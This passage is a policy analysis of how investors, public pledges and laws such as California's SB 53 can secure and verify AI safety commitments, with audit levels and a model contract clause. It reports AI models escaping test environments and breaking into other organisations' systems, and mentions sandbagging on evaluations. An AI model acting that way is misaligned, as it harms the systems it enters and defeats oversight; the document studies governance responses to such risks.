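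Private investors can still influence OpenAI. In November 2023 its board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. Investors had plenty of power in this case, but they used it to reverse a decision by the board, which was supposed to oversee management.

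OpenAI also agreed to remove barriers for religious organisations as part of a lawsuit settlement, according to ADF, which had sued the company over discounts on behalf of a Christian non-profit. OpenAI declined to discuss the matter with Bloomberg. The case shows that an unlisted developer can be pressured into changing a policy, but ADF had a client who could claim a specific loss. Someone worried about what a future model might do would find it harder to sue.

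### Proposals about catastrophic risk

No known withdrawal agreement at any of these seven companies concerns catastrophic risk from advanced AI. None of the six shareholder proposals on Microsoft's 2025 ballot concerned that risk either. The closest case is MÉDAC's proposal in Canada, which cited the danger of human extinction, but CIBC, the company that settled it, is a bank.

An investor may have withdrawn such a proposal before anyone published it. Even so, the incentives make a strong promise unlikely. A vote puts little pressure on developers with powerful founders. It could matter more at Microsoft and Amazon, but support for AI proposals has mostly been low, and investors may see catastrophic risk as remote from this year's profits.

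Microsoft and Amazon still give investors the best chance of winning such promises, partly because both sell other developers' models through their cloud services. An investor could ask what safety testing they require before they offer a model from OpenAI or Anthropic to customers. Promising to publish those requirements would be a modest AI disclosure commitment, while promising to refuse models that failed the tests would be an AI safety commitment. The promise to refuse models could also affect developers whose own shareholders can't force a change.

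## How could an outsider check an AI safety promise?

Suppose Amazon promised an investor not to sell any AI model that failed a safety test. To check, an outsider would need to know what the test was, which models had taken it, how they scored and whether Amazon had sold any that failed. Customers could see which models were on sale, but probably none of the rest.

How much an outsider can check depends largely on what the company has promised to do.

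| Promise | Evidence that the company kept it | Who can see the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | The policy, with a date | Anyone |
| Change a board committee's charter | The new charter, and minutes showing that the committee discusses AI | Anyone can read a posted charter, but the minutes are private |
| Test models before release | A list of all models, with the tests, dates and results for each | Staff and any outside testers |
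| Restrict a use | Contracts, technical blocks and records of what customers do | The company sees some of it, and customers or people harmed may see the rest |
| Pay for outside review | The reviewer's contract and full report | The company and the reviewer |

### Keeping the wording and missing the point

A promise to publish a policy is the easiest kind to check, but also the easiest to keep without changing anything. The company can publish principles too general to violate, or repackage a page it already has. Even a detailed policy doesn't show what the company does. By May 2025, 12 companies had published safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) write in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that it often remains unclear whether companies follow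 these frameworks.

An outsider can tell that a company has weakened its policy only by comparing it with an earlier copy, so investors should save a dated copy on the day the policy appears. Someone who first visited Bank of America's website after the bank removed its Arctic restrictions wouldn't have known they had existed.

After a board adds AI to a committee's charter, the committee could stop paying attention to the subject without the charter changing. It might discuss AI for only ten minutes a year. An investor could ask the company to report annually how often the committee discussed AI and whether it saw the results of safety tests. The report would still be the company's own account, but a false report would carry more legal risk than silence.

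A promise to test before release is weaker than it sounds, because a company can choose an easy test, or test its best-behaved model and release another. It can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that recent high-profile incidents involved models that the public couldn't yet use. For example, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission, according to Mascellino in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). A promise that applied only at release would have taken effect too late to prevent these incidents.

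If the company later skips a test, outsiders may not know. They can notice a missing result only if the company has promised to publish one for every model.

A restriction on use is even harder to check, because customers hold some of the evidence. A company could ban mass surveillance in its terms of service and never check whether customers comply. Microsoft's first review of its work for Israel's military found no misuse, but a newspaper later found some. An outsider can see a change to the published terms, but not a private exception for one large customer.

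Outside review should help with all of these problems, but a company can also keep a promise of outside review in form only. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Each promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the work. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on time and still wait years for the report.

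Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what independence means. A firm that helped design a company's safety controls might therefore assess them itself, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of its review. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but the accord does leave these terms undefined. It has no announced enforcement mechanism either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding".

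Companies can also reveal very little about a review. Homewood and colleagues describe a range of options, from saying nothing to publishing a detailed report. In their minimalist version, the company announces that a review took place and doesn't delay any product, whatever the reviewer found. If it later dropped the reviews, the only sign would be that the announcements stopped.

### Why AI is harder to check than donations or emissions

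The political donations a company reports for 2026 won't change later. The groups that received the money may also have records, which is how a shareholder could point to discrepancies in Aetna's reports. Emissions are harder to measure, but companies report them in tonnes using widely shared methods, so outsiders can compare one year with the next. AI safety tests give outsiders far fewer fixed facts, independent records and shared methods to rely on.

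The product also keeps changing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) explain that a developer can alter how an AI system behaves without touching the model itself, by changing the system's hidden instructions, loosening a filter or connecting a new tool. Suppose a company tests a chatbot that can't use the internet, then gives it a web browser a week later. The test result was accurate, but it no longer describes the current product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

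Developers also run many versions at once, including cheaper models, versions for particular customers and internal ones with fewer restrictions, so a good result for the best-known product is weak evidence about the others. Safe parts can also be harmful in combination. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation might still help if someone splits the task into harmless-looking steps.

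Test results also depend heavily on method. When testers find no dangerous ability, the model may be safe, or they may not have tried hard enough. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 2 percent of independent attempts. Ten attempts would all miss the problem 82 percent of the time (0.98^10), while 200 would all miss it less than 2 percent of the time (0.98^200). A company that made ten attempts and one that made 200 could both truthfully say they had tested the model.

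The testers' skill matters as much as their persistence, since an expert may find a way around safeguards that an amateur would miss. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which would make its score misleading. The model may even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. An outsider who sees only a score can't rule out any of these problems.

Some details are too dangerous for companies to solve the problem by publishing everything. A full account of how a model helped someone plan a biological attack could help the next attacker. The test questions and answers may also contain information that nobody should publish, and a public test can end up in the training data of later models. Companies therefore have a good reason to keep some results private, but they can also use it as an excuse to hide embarrassing ones.

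### Can an auditor confirm what nobody can publish?

Many people who work on AI auditing think an outside auditor could check a company's safety promise without making its confidential records public. Listed companies already show their confidential accounts to auditors, who publish an opinion that investors can use without seeing every invoice. An AI auditor could similarly examine private test results and internal records, then say publicly whether the company had kept its promise.

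An outsider who relied on an audit would have to trust the auditor instead of the company. That is an improvement because the facts needed to judge whether an auditor is trustworthy are mostly safe to publish. The public can learn who paid the auditor, what the auditor examined and whether the company refused access to anything, without learning how to misuse a model.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes such audits. Miles Brundage, who formerly led policy research at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). It has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies, according to The Decoder. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which AVERI staff wrote with researchers from dozens of other organisations, is the most detailed plan for them so far.

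To protect secrets, Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could work at the company's offices or on monitored laptops, and that different auditors could see different parts of the system. The tests would also have to be hidden from the company so that it couldn't train its models to pass them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have tried software that lets each side keep its secrets from the other, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

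There is some evidence that outside testing finds real problems. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have tested models before release and found safety issues that the developers then fixed. Homewood and colleagues also cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers.

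Giving outsiders access creates risks, however. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. A leak of the AI model itself could be especially serious, because a thief could then run the model without the developer's safeguards.

Auditors' financial dependence on their clients is probably the bigger problem. Brundage and colleagues cite as a warning the collapse of Enron, whose auditor depended heavily on large clients. A common guideline in other fields is that an auditor shouldn't earn more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from one client. A specialist firm might struggle to meet this guideline because there are so few leading AI developers. If it audited seven developers for equal fees, each would provide about 14 percent of its income.

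Experts are scarce too, and many own stock in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning such stock directly and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. They also want researchers to find ways to pay auditors without making them dependent on the companies they audit. Until such a way is found, an auditor may worry that it will lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report.

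Homewood and colleagues distinguish a compliance review, which checks whether a company followed its own rules, from an adequacy review, which checks whether those rules are good enough. A company with a very weak safety policy could easily pass an honest compliance review, so an investor needs to know which kind of review the company has promised.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in depth that an outsider learns very little from the word "audit" alone. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident the auditor can be. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

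| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, using the model much as a customer would, with some private documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Obvious dangerous abilities and failed safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice, secret models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2 | Months, with a partial view of the model's workings, internal records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Careless practices and selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, sophisticated fraud |
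| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to cheat |

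Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for developers of highly capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-year, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. They considered AAL-4 infeasible at the time.

The audit level needed depends on the promise. If a company promises to test one named model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks, an AAL-1 audit could provide useful evidence. If it promises to test every model, the auditor must also confirm that there are no undisclosed ones. That could require AAL-3, because the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power to rule out a large secret training run. The broader promise could therefore cost several times more to verify.

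These levels are a proposal, not an accepted standard, and some of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell audits. In December 2025, actual practice fell far short of the proposal. Most outside testers had only an ordinary user's access, and those with more usually worked under confidential contracts. Companies sometimes didn't name their testers. Brundage and colleagues cite a few exceptions. They consider one of these, a review of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage the company's work, to be among the first AAL-1 audits. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, did the review.

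The AI Evaluator Forum has published a voluntary standard, AEF-1, that covers a tester's independence, access and openness about methods. An investor could easily cite it in an agreement. But Bodkin and colleagues note that the standard doesn't require access to the developer's code, its development process or the people who built the system.

Interviewing staff may also become less useful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code, so their engineers may not fully understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors pick important pieces of work and ask the staff responsible to explain them without help from AI. If the staff couldn't, the company would have to stop developing that part until they could. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published audit scheme for leading developers that requires such explanations before development can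 continue.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

A company might instead offer to get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, published in December 2023. According to *CEDAR-42001* (2026), the standard covers leadership, planning, day-to-day operation, performance reviews and improvement, and includes a reference list of controls. An outside body audits the organisation and certifies that it meets the requirements.

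The certificate shows that the company has a documented process for identifying and handling AI risks, and that someone outside the company has audited it. It doesn't show that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A developer could always follow a careful procedure for deciding whether to release a model and still accept risks that most people would find alarming. Certification also doesn't automatically mean that a company complies with the European Union's AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out.

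The certificate has one advantage over the White House accord in that rules govern who can issue it. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements meant to support the competence and consistency of certifying bodies (ISO/IEC, 2025).

Anthropic and OpenAI already hold accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development as well as products, according to Bodkin and colleagues. An investor who accepted a promise from either company to obtain this certification could easily verify it but would gain nothing. At a company with no formal process for managing AI, the same promise could be a worthwhile first step.

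### Rewriting a vague promise

A developer might offer to "strengthen the safety testing of its advanced AI models" if an investor withdraws a proposal. Almost any extra test would satisfy this promise, and an outsider couldn't tell when the company had broken it. A checkable version might read as follows.

| Term | Wording |
|---|---|
| Scope | This agreement covers every general-purpose AI model the company trains. It also covers any later version that the company trains further, connects to a new tool or gives weaker safeguards. |
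| Date | From March 1, 2027 to September 30, 2030, the company will complete the test before anyone outside the development and testing teams uses a covered model or version. |
| Measure | The reviewer will set 200 simulated break-ins to computer systems and record how many the model completes without human help, with its safeguards on and off. If it completes more than ten with safeguards on, the company will not let anyone else use it until it passes a new test. |
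| Reviewer | The parties will name the reviewer in this agreement. The company will pay a fixed fee in advance each year and may not use the reviewer for consulting. |
| Public report | By October 31 each year, the company will publish a statement signed by the reviewer. It will list every covered model and version, the dates of its test and first use, whether it passed, and any access the company refused. |
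| Notice of changes | The company will announce any change to these terms, including a change of reviewer, on its website and in a Form 8-K at least 60 days in advance. It will keep earlier versions online. |
| Right to file again | If the company misses a deadline, breaks a term or announces a change, it will put a new proposal from the investor on the ballot at its next annual meeting. This applies even if Rule 14a-8 no longer exists or the investor has sold shares and bought them back. |

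The scope includes internal use because a model can cause harm before its release. It includes later versions because the company could otherwise avoid the promise by calling a new model an update. It covers only one danger, computer break-ins, because nobody could say when the company had finished testing for "all serious risks."

A start date makes clear when the duty begins. The end date matters too, because courts are reluctant to enforce promises that last forever. An investor might prefer a longer term, but a test designed in 2027 could be nearly worthless by 2035.

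The measure defines "testing" so that a model can fail. The limit of ten out of 200 is an illustration, and the parties would need expert advice to choose a sensible one. They should set the limit before seeing any results, which makes it harder for anyone to explain away a bad score. The reviewer should choose the tasks and keep them secret, so that the company can't train its models on them. Testing without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be if someone got around them.

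Naming the reviewer stops the company from looking for a lenient one after signing. Paying in advance means the reviewer can't lose that year's fee over a bad result, though it may still hope to be hired again. The ban on consulting keeps the reviewer from having to assess its own advice.

Anyone can compare the list of models in the annual statement with the models the company sells and notice if one is missing. Customers can't see internal models, so the reviewer would need much deeper access to confirm that the list was complete. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that results improve when lead auditors must sign their findings. The statement can omit the methods of attack to protect the public, but it must disclose that a model failed.

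The October deadline leaves the investor about a month to file again if proposals are due in early December.

If the company had to announce a reversal publicly, outsiders wouldn't need to search for it. Keeping the old terms online lets newcomers see what the company used to promise. If a failed test or a delayed model were important enough to affect the share price, the parties would have to follow Regulation FD, so the reviewer's contract should include a duty of confidentiality.

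The right to file again gives the investor a way to respond if the company breaks its promise. Microsoft's promise to keep accepting proposals through 2027 shows that such a term is plausible. The rest of the clause goes well beyond anything a company is known to have promised in return for an investor withdrawing an AI proposal. If an investor could keep only two terms, the best would probably be the signed annual list and public notice of changes, because they require little of the company and help outsiders most.

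### When is a costly promise worth keeping?

A company that cared only about money would compare the cost of keeping its promise with the expected cost of breaking it. Let c be the cost of complying, p the chance that someone sees a breach, and L the company's loss if they do. Breaking the promise saves c but costs p × L on average, so the company keeps it when

p × L > c

If compliance costs $2 million and a discovered breach would cost $10 million, the probability of discovery, p, must exceed 2/10, or 20 percent, for compliance to cost less than the expected loss from a breach. These figures are illustrative, but $2 million is a plausible price for testing, since four AAL-1 reviews would cost between $1.2 million and $2.4 million at the rates Brundage and colleagues suggest.

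Better evidence of a breach won't deter a company if the penalty is too small. If the only consequence were another proposal, which the SEC estimates would cost the company roughly $49,000, it would save money by breaking a promise that costs $2 million to keep, even if everyone found out. The company has to risk a larger loss, such as losing customers or votes for its directors.

Keeping some promises costs far more than testing. If a failed test delayed a model and cost the company $50 million in sales, a $10 million loss would not be enough to deter it from breaking its promise, even if p were 100 percent. An investor should worry most about such a promise when a model has failed, because keeping it then becomes expensive.

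In the clause, a signed public list raises p, and the right to file again raises L. Protecting employees who report a skipped test would also raise p, because employees may be the only people who know the test was skipped.

The condition is too simple, partly because it assumes that a breach has only one chance of being discovered. If a skipped test had a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, the chance over three years would be 1 − 0.9^3, or 27 percent, which is enough in the first example. But the manager who skipped the test may have left by then, and even one who stays may personally bear little of the loss.

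It also leaves out false accusations. If a company that kept its promise still had a chance q of appearing to have broken it, the condition would become (p − q) × L > c. With q at 5 percent, p would have to exceed 25 percent instead of 20. False accusations therefore weaken the incentive to comply, even if the reviewer catches every breach.

Testing can recover some of its cost by finding faults before customers do. Many managers also keep their word because they think they should. Fear of discovery alone can't easily explain why companies kept most of the agreements Haan studied, since some investors never checked. But those promises cost little to keep, so they don't show what a company would do if honesty cost it $50 million.

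A company may also have a third choice, which is to do the minimum that technically satisfies the agreement. If it promised only to "strengthen" testing, it could add one test, which might cost almost nothing, and nobody could prove a breach. More precise wording could change that company's decision, but raising p or L wouldn't.

Finally, L counts only what the company loses. If an untested model helped criminals shut down a hospital, most of the harm would fall on patients. Breaking its promise could therefore be profitable for the company even when keeping it would have been far better for everyone else.

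## How does private dialogue compare with votes, public pledges and law?

Investors can use private talks to push a company to handle AI more safely. Shareholders can also vote on a proposal, companies can make public pledges, and lawmakers can require companies to act.

| Route | Who can see the commitment | Who can enforce it | How a company can get out of it | Which companies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
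| Private dialogue | Often only the two sides | The investor, mainly by filing again | Quietly, if outsiders don't know the terms | Any company willing to talk to its investors |
| Shareholder vote | Everyone sees the request and the board's reply, but there may be no commitment | Usually nobody, because most votes are advisory | By ignoring the vote | Listed companies, though founders can often block a proposal |
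| Public pledge | Everyone | Usually nobody, unless the pledge misled people | By announcing a change, or by doing nothing | Companies that choose to sign |
| Law | The public sees some documents and regulators see more | Regulators and attorneys general | By rewriting its own safety policy, where the law allows that | Mainly developers of the most powerful models |

Private dialogue compares poorly with votes, public pledges and law, except in the range of companies it reaches. That reach matters because seven of the nine known AI withdrawal agreements are with companies that mainly use AI, such as banks and health insurers, while the new American laws on advanced AI cover only the companies that develop it.

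### Losing a vote in public

On June 16, 2026, shareholders of Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, voted on a proposal asking the company to pledge to respect human rights and follow international standards when using AI. SHARE, which had earlier negotiated with UnitedHealth, filed the proposal for the United Church of Canada's pension plan. Shopify's board called it a "solution in search of a problem", and shareholders rejected it, as McLauchlan reports in *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal* (2026).

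SHARE had expected to lose because some of Shopify's shares carry extra votes. In 2022 the company approved 40 percent of the voting power for its chief executive, Tobi Lütke. If he casts 40 percent of all votes against a proposal, it needs more than 83 percent of the remaining votes to pass (0.5 ÷ 0.6). Shopify announced the proposal's defeat without saying how the votes had split, according to The Canadian Press' *Shopify shareholders shoot down proposal to create AI policy* (2026).

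Walmart's shareholders had rejected an AI proposal twelve days earlier. United for Respect, which campaigns for retail workers, wanted a report on how the company's use of AI affected its employees' well-being. Reuters' *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report* (2026) gives the preliminary result without a percentage. Support was probably low, since AI proposals averaged 7.9 percent that season.

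Even a defeated proposal puts a lot on the public record. Anyone can read what SHARE asked for and why Shopify's board refused. The board said the company's contracts and terms of service already set clear guardrails for AI. Dolapo Makinde of SHARE replied that those documents don't show how Shopify manages the risks, and readers can check the terms of service to judge who is right. The public learned much less from the AFL-CIO's deals with Comcast and Disney, even though the union federation won a promise and SHARE didn't.

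The Walmart vote also let an employee speak publicly. Ava Williams, who works nights at a store in Spokane, Washington, said that AI-driven standards were causing injuries and burnout, and that workers sometimes felt pressure to skip steps such as checking for expired products. If United for Respect had raised these concerns in a private meeting, shoppers would probably never have heard about them.

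But neither company promised anything, and a board can cite a proposal's heavy defeat as proof that its shareholders are satisfied. In its campaign for Canada's voluntary AI code, MÉDAC approached 14 companies. Nine put the proposal to a vote, and shareholders rejected it. MÉDAC withdrew the proposal at others after talks, and the only signature known to have resulted from the campaign, CIBC's, came from one of those withdrawals. CIBC may have been the most willing of the 14, so this is weak evidence that talks work better than votes. At current levels of support, though, a vote is much more likely to publicise a dispute than to win a commitment.

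### How well companies keep public pledges

In 2023 the Biden administration persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had brought in outsiders to attack its models and find weaknesses. They gave a company a point only if its own publications showed that it had done what it promised.

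The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 percent), and Apple lowest, with four (13 percent). The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The average score on the three questions about this was 17 percent, or about eight of 48 possible points, and eleven companies scored zero.

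A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because Wang and colleagues counted only what the company had published. The companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, except under the commitment on public reporting. Some also had good reasons not to, since a detailed account of how a company guards its models could help someone steal them. The scores measure how much an outsider can confirm, which may be much less than what the companies did.

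This 53 percent therefore can't be fairly compared with the three-quarters of promises that companies kept in the main studies of withdrawal agreements. Ceres mostly asked investors who could question the company directly, and Haan studied promises to publish something. The nine AI withdrawal agreements are a closer comparison. Outsiders can see a result for four of them, or 44 percent, but nine agreements are too few to show that either route is better.

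The public pledge does have the clear advantage that researchers could score companies on it, because they had the full text of the commitments and a list of signatories. They could not have written 30 questions to score Comcast's promise to improve its disclosure on AI.

The 2023 commitments were still too vague in places. One scoring question, taken from the commitments, is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, which people could easily answer differently. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show that a company had fulfilled them, and suggest that companies report on each commitment six months after making it. They also want those reports to identify what the companies changed because of the pledge, which the paper's scores can't show.

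Companies made stronger promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), the signatories agreed to set limits on the risk they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits. No investor is known to have won a promise like that by withdrawing a proposal.

The signatories also agreed to publish a safety framework, but by late 2025 eight of the 20 hadn't done so. The other 12, listed in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. The pledge thus reached OpenAI, which has no public shareholders, and Meta, whose founder can defeat any proposal. But publishing a framework is much easier than holding back a profitable model, and the number of published frameworks doesn't show whether a company would hold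 one back.

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, shows that a company can drop a demanding pledge. The policy originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

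That argument is reasonable, since a pause by one company does little if its competitors ignore it. But Anthropic could have foreseen this when it made the commitment in 2023, so the episode is a good reason to doubt other promises that would put a developer behind its rivals. Because the commitment was public, critics could see what Anthropic had dropped and object. If Anthropic had made the promise only in a letter to an investor, the public might never have known that the company had dropped it.

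### The White House accord

The newest public pledge is the accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’*). At first it set no dates.

The companies agreed on dates on December 3, as Stan reports:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
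| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Only the plan for technical controls has to be public. A company could meet the other deadlines without naming its auditor, publishing its standards or saying whether the committee had met. The committee deadline is also only an aim, so a company that missed it wouldn't have broken its commitment.

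The accord addresses a real danger. Its controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. OpenAI's experimental AI agents had done this in July 2026, when they broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

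The accord's effect is less clear. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time", but Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation that Trump continues to oppose.

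Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but didn't sign the accord. No founder can decide a shareholder vote at either company, so the accord doesn't cover two developers that investors have a relatively good chance of influencing.

### What the law makes developers disclose

Three laws now require disclosures from developers of advanced AI.

| Law | What developers must publish | What they must give regulators | Maximum penalty | Status |
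|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments for new models | Reports of serious incidents, and summaries of the risks of using models internally | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A safety framework | Company disclosures, and incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
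| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | A summary of the training data | Technical documents and, on demand, access to the model | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 |

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, as Mayer Brown (2025) explains. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

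Even this law relies partly on confidentiality. An analysis for the California State Assembly shows that legislators dropped the requirement to publicly disclose risk assessments for models that a company uses internally. The company instead sends summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Californians can't get these summaries or the incident reports through public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will combine the cases and omit the companies' names, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

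The law also didn't cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the incident that made it look most necessary. California concluded that the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). This may be because legislators had narrowed some categories of incident to those that caused harm. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

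The penalties are small for companies of this size because legislators cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. If a promised set of tests costs $2 million, a single $1 million penalty won't deter a company that cares only about money from skipping them, even if it is certain to be caught. If a court treated four untested models as four violations, the total could reach $4 million, and a chance of discovery above 50 percent would deter the company.

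New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write new rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Shareholders and other ordinary people can't sue under it. The attorney general brings the cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

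The European law gives regulators far more power. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the Commission. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and restrict its sale in the EU. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation. But most of what the Commission learns stays confidential, so the European public has to trust the regulator.

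### Turning a private promise into a legal duty

Investors could use SB 53 to make a private promise enforceable. An investor could agree to withdraw a proposal once the developer had added a specific safety test to the framework that the law requires it to publish. The developer would then have a legal duty to run the test, because the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a developer that fails to follow its own framework (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

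This would solve several problems with ordinary withdrawal agreements. Anyone could read the promise, and the duty would continue even if the investor sold its shares or the SEC abolished Rule 14a-8. The company could still change its framework, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days, so it couldn't drop the test as quietly as Bank of America dropped its Arctic restrictions.

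A dispute over OpenAI's framework shows how outsiders could use such a promise. In May 2026 OpenAI said in its framework that it would rate each new model from one to three on four risks, including cyberattacks and loss of human control. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, looked for these ratings in the documents for three later releases and found none. It accuses OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026).

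OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the models under a separate policy, its Preparedness Framework, and rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability at the highest level of risk. The Midas Project replies that this policy doesn't cover loss of control. The dispute may depend on whether OpenAI rated the models privately and whether it had to publish the ratings. Whoever is right, a small group with no inside information could notice that something was missing because both the promise and the results were supposed to be public.

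Only the attorney general can enforce the framework, so an investor would still depend on someone else to act. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, so it is a poor fit for other promises, such as one about how an insurer's software handles claims.

The bigger problem is that companies write their own frameworks. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune. A company that knows it must follow whatever it writes has a good reason to write something vague. It may therefore be less willing to agree to an investor's request for a binding test than to a request for a private assurance.

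Companies can also be sued for misleading the public about safety. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, and alleges that OpenAI assured people it tested experimental models under strict control while failing to follow its own policies.

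The claims against OpenAI in this case remain allegations, but the lawsuit shows that a public assurance can carry legal risk even when no law required it. An assurance that only one investor has read can't mislead the public in the same way.

### The case for confidential talks

One advantage of private talks is candour. A manager may admit to a trusted investor that a safety system has failed, but would never put that in a proxy statement. Companies tend to become more guarded once they fear a lawsuit. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

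Some facts are also too dangerous to publish, such as how a company detects employees who might steal a model. Governments accept this too. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a voluntary federal programme that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release, in return for confidentiality and protection of their intellectual property.

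Private talks can also be quick. UnitedHealth published its section on responsible AI within about two months of SHARE announcing their agreement, whereas the final version of New York's law takes effect nine months after the governor signed it. But other talks are slow, and Royal Bank of Canada took more than two years to publish the AI principles that Federated Hermes had requested. An investor who hears early about plans for a model may be able to change them while that is still easy. By the time shareholders vote, the company may have been selling the model for months.

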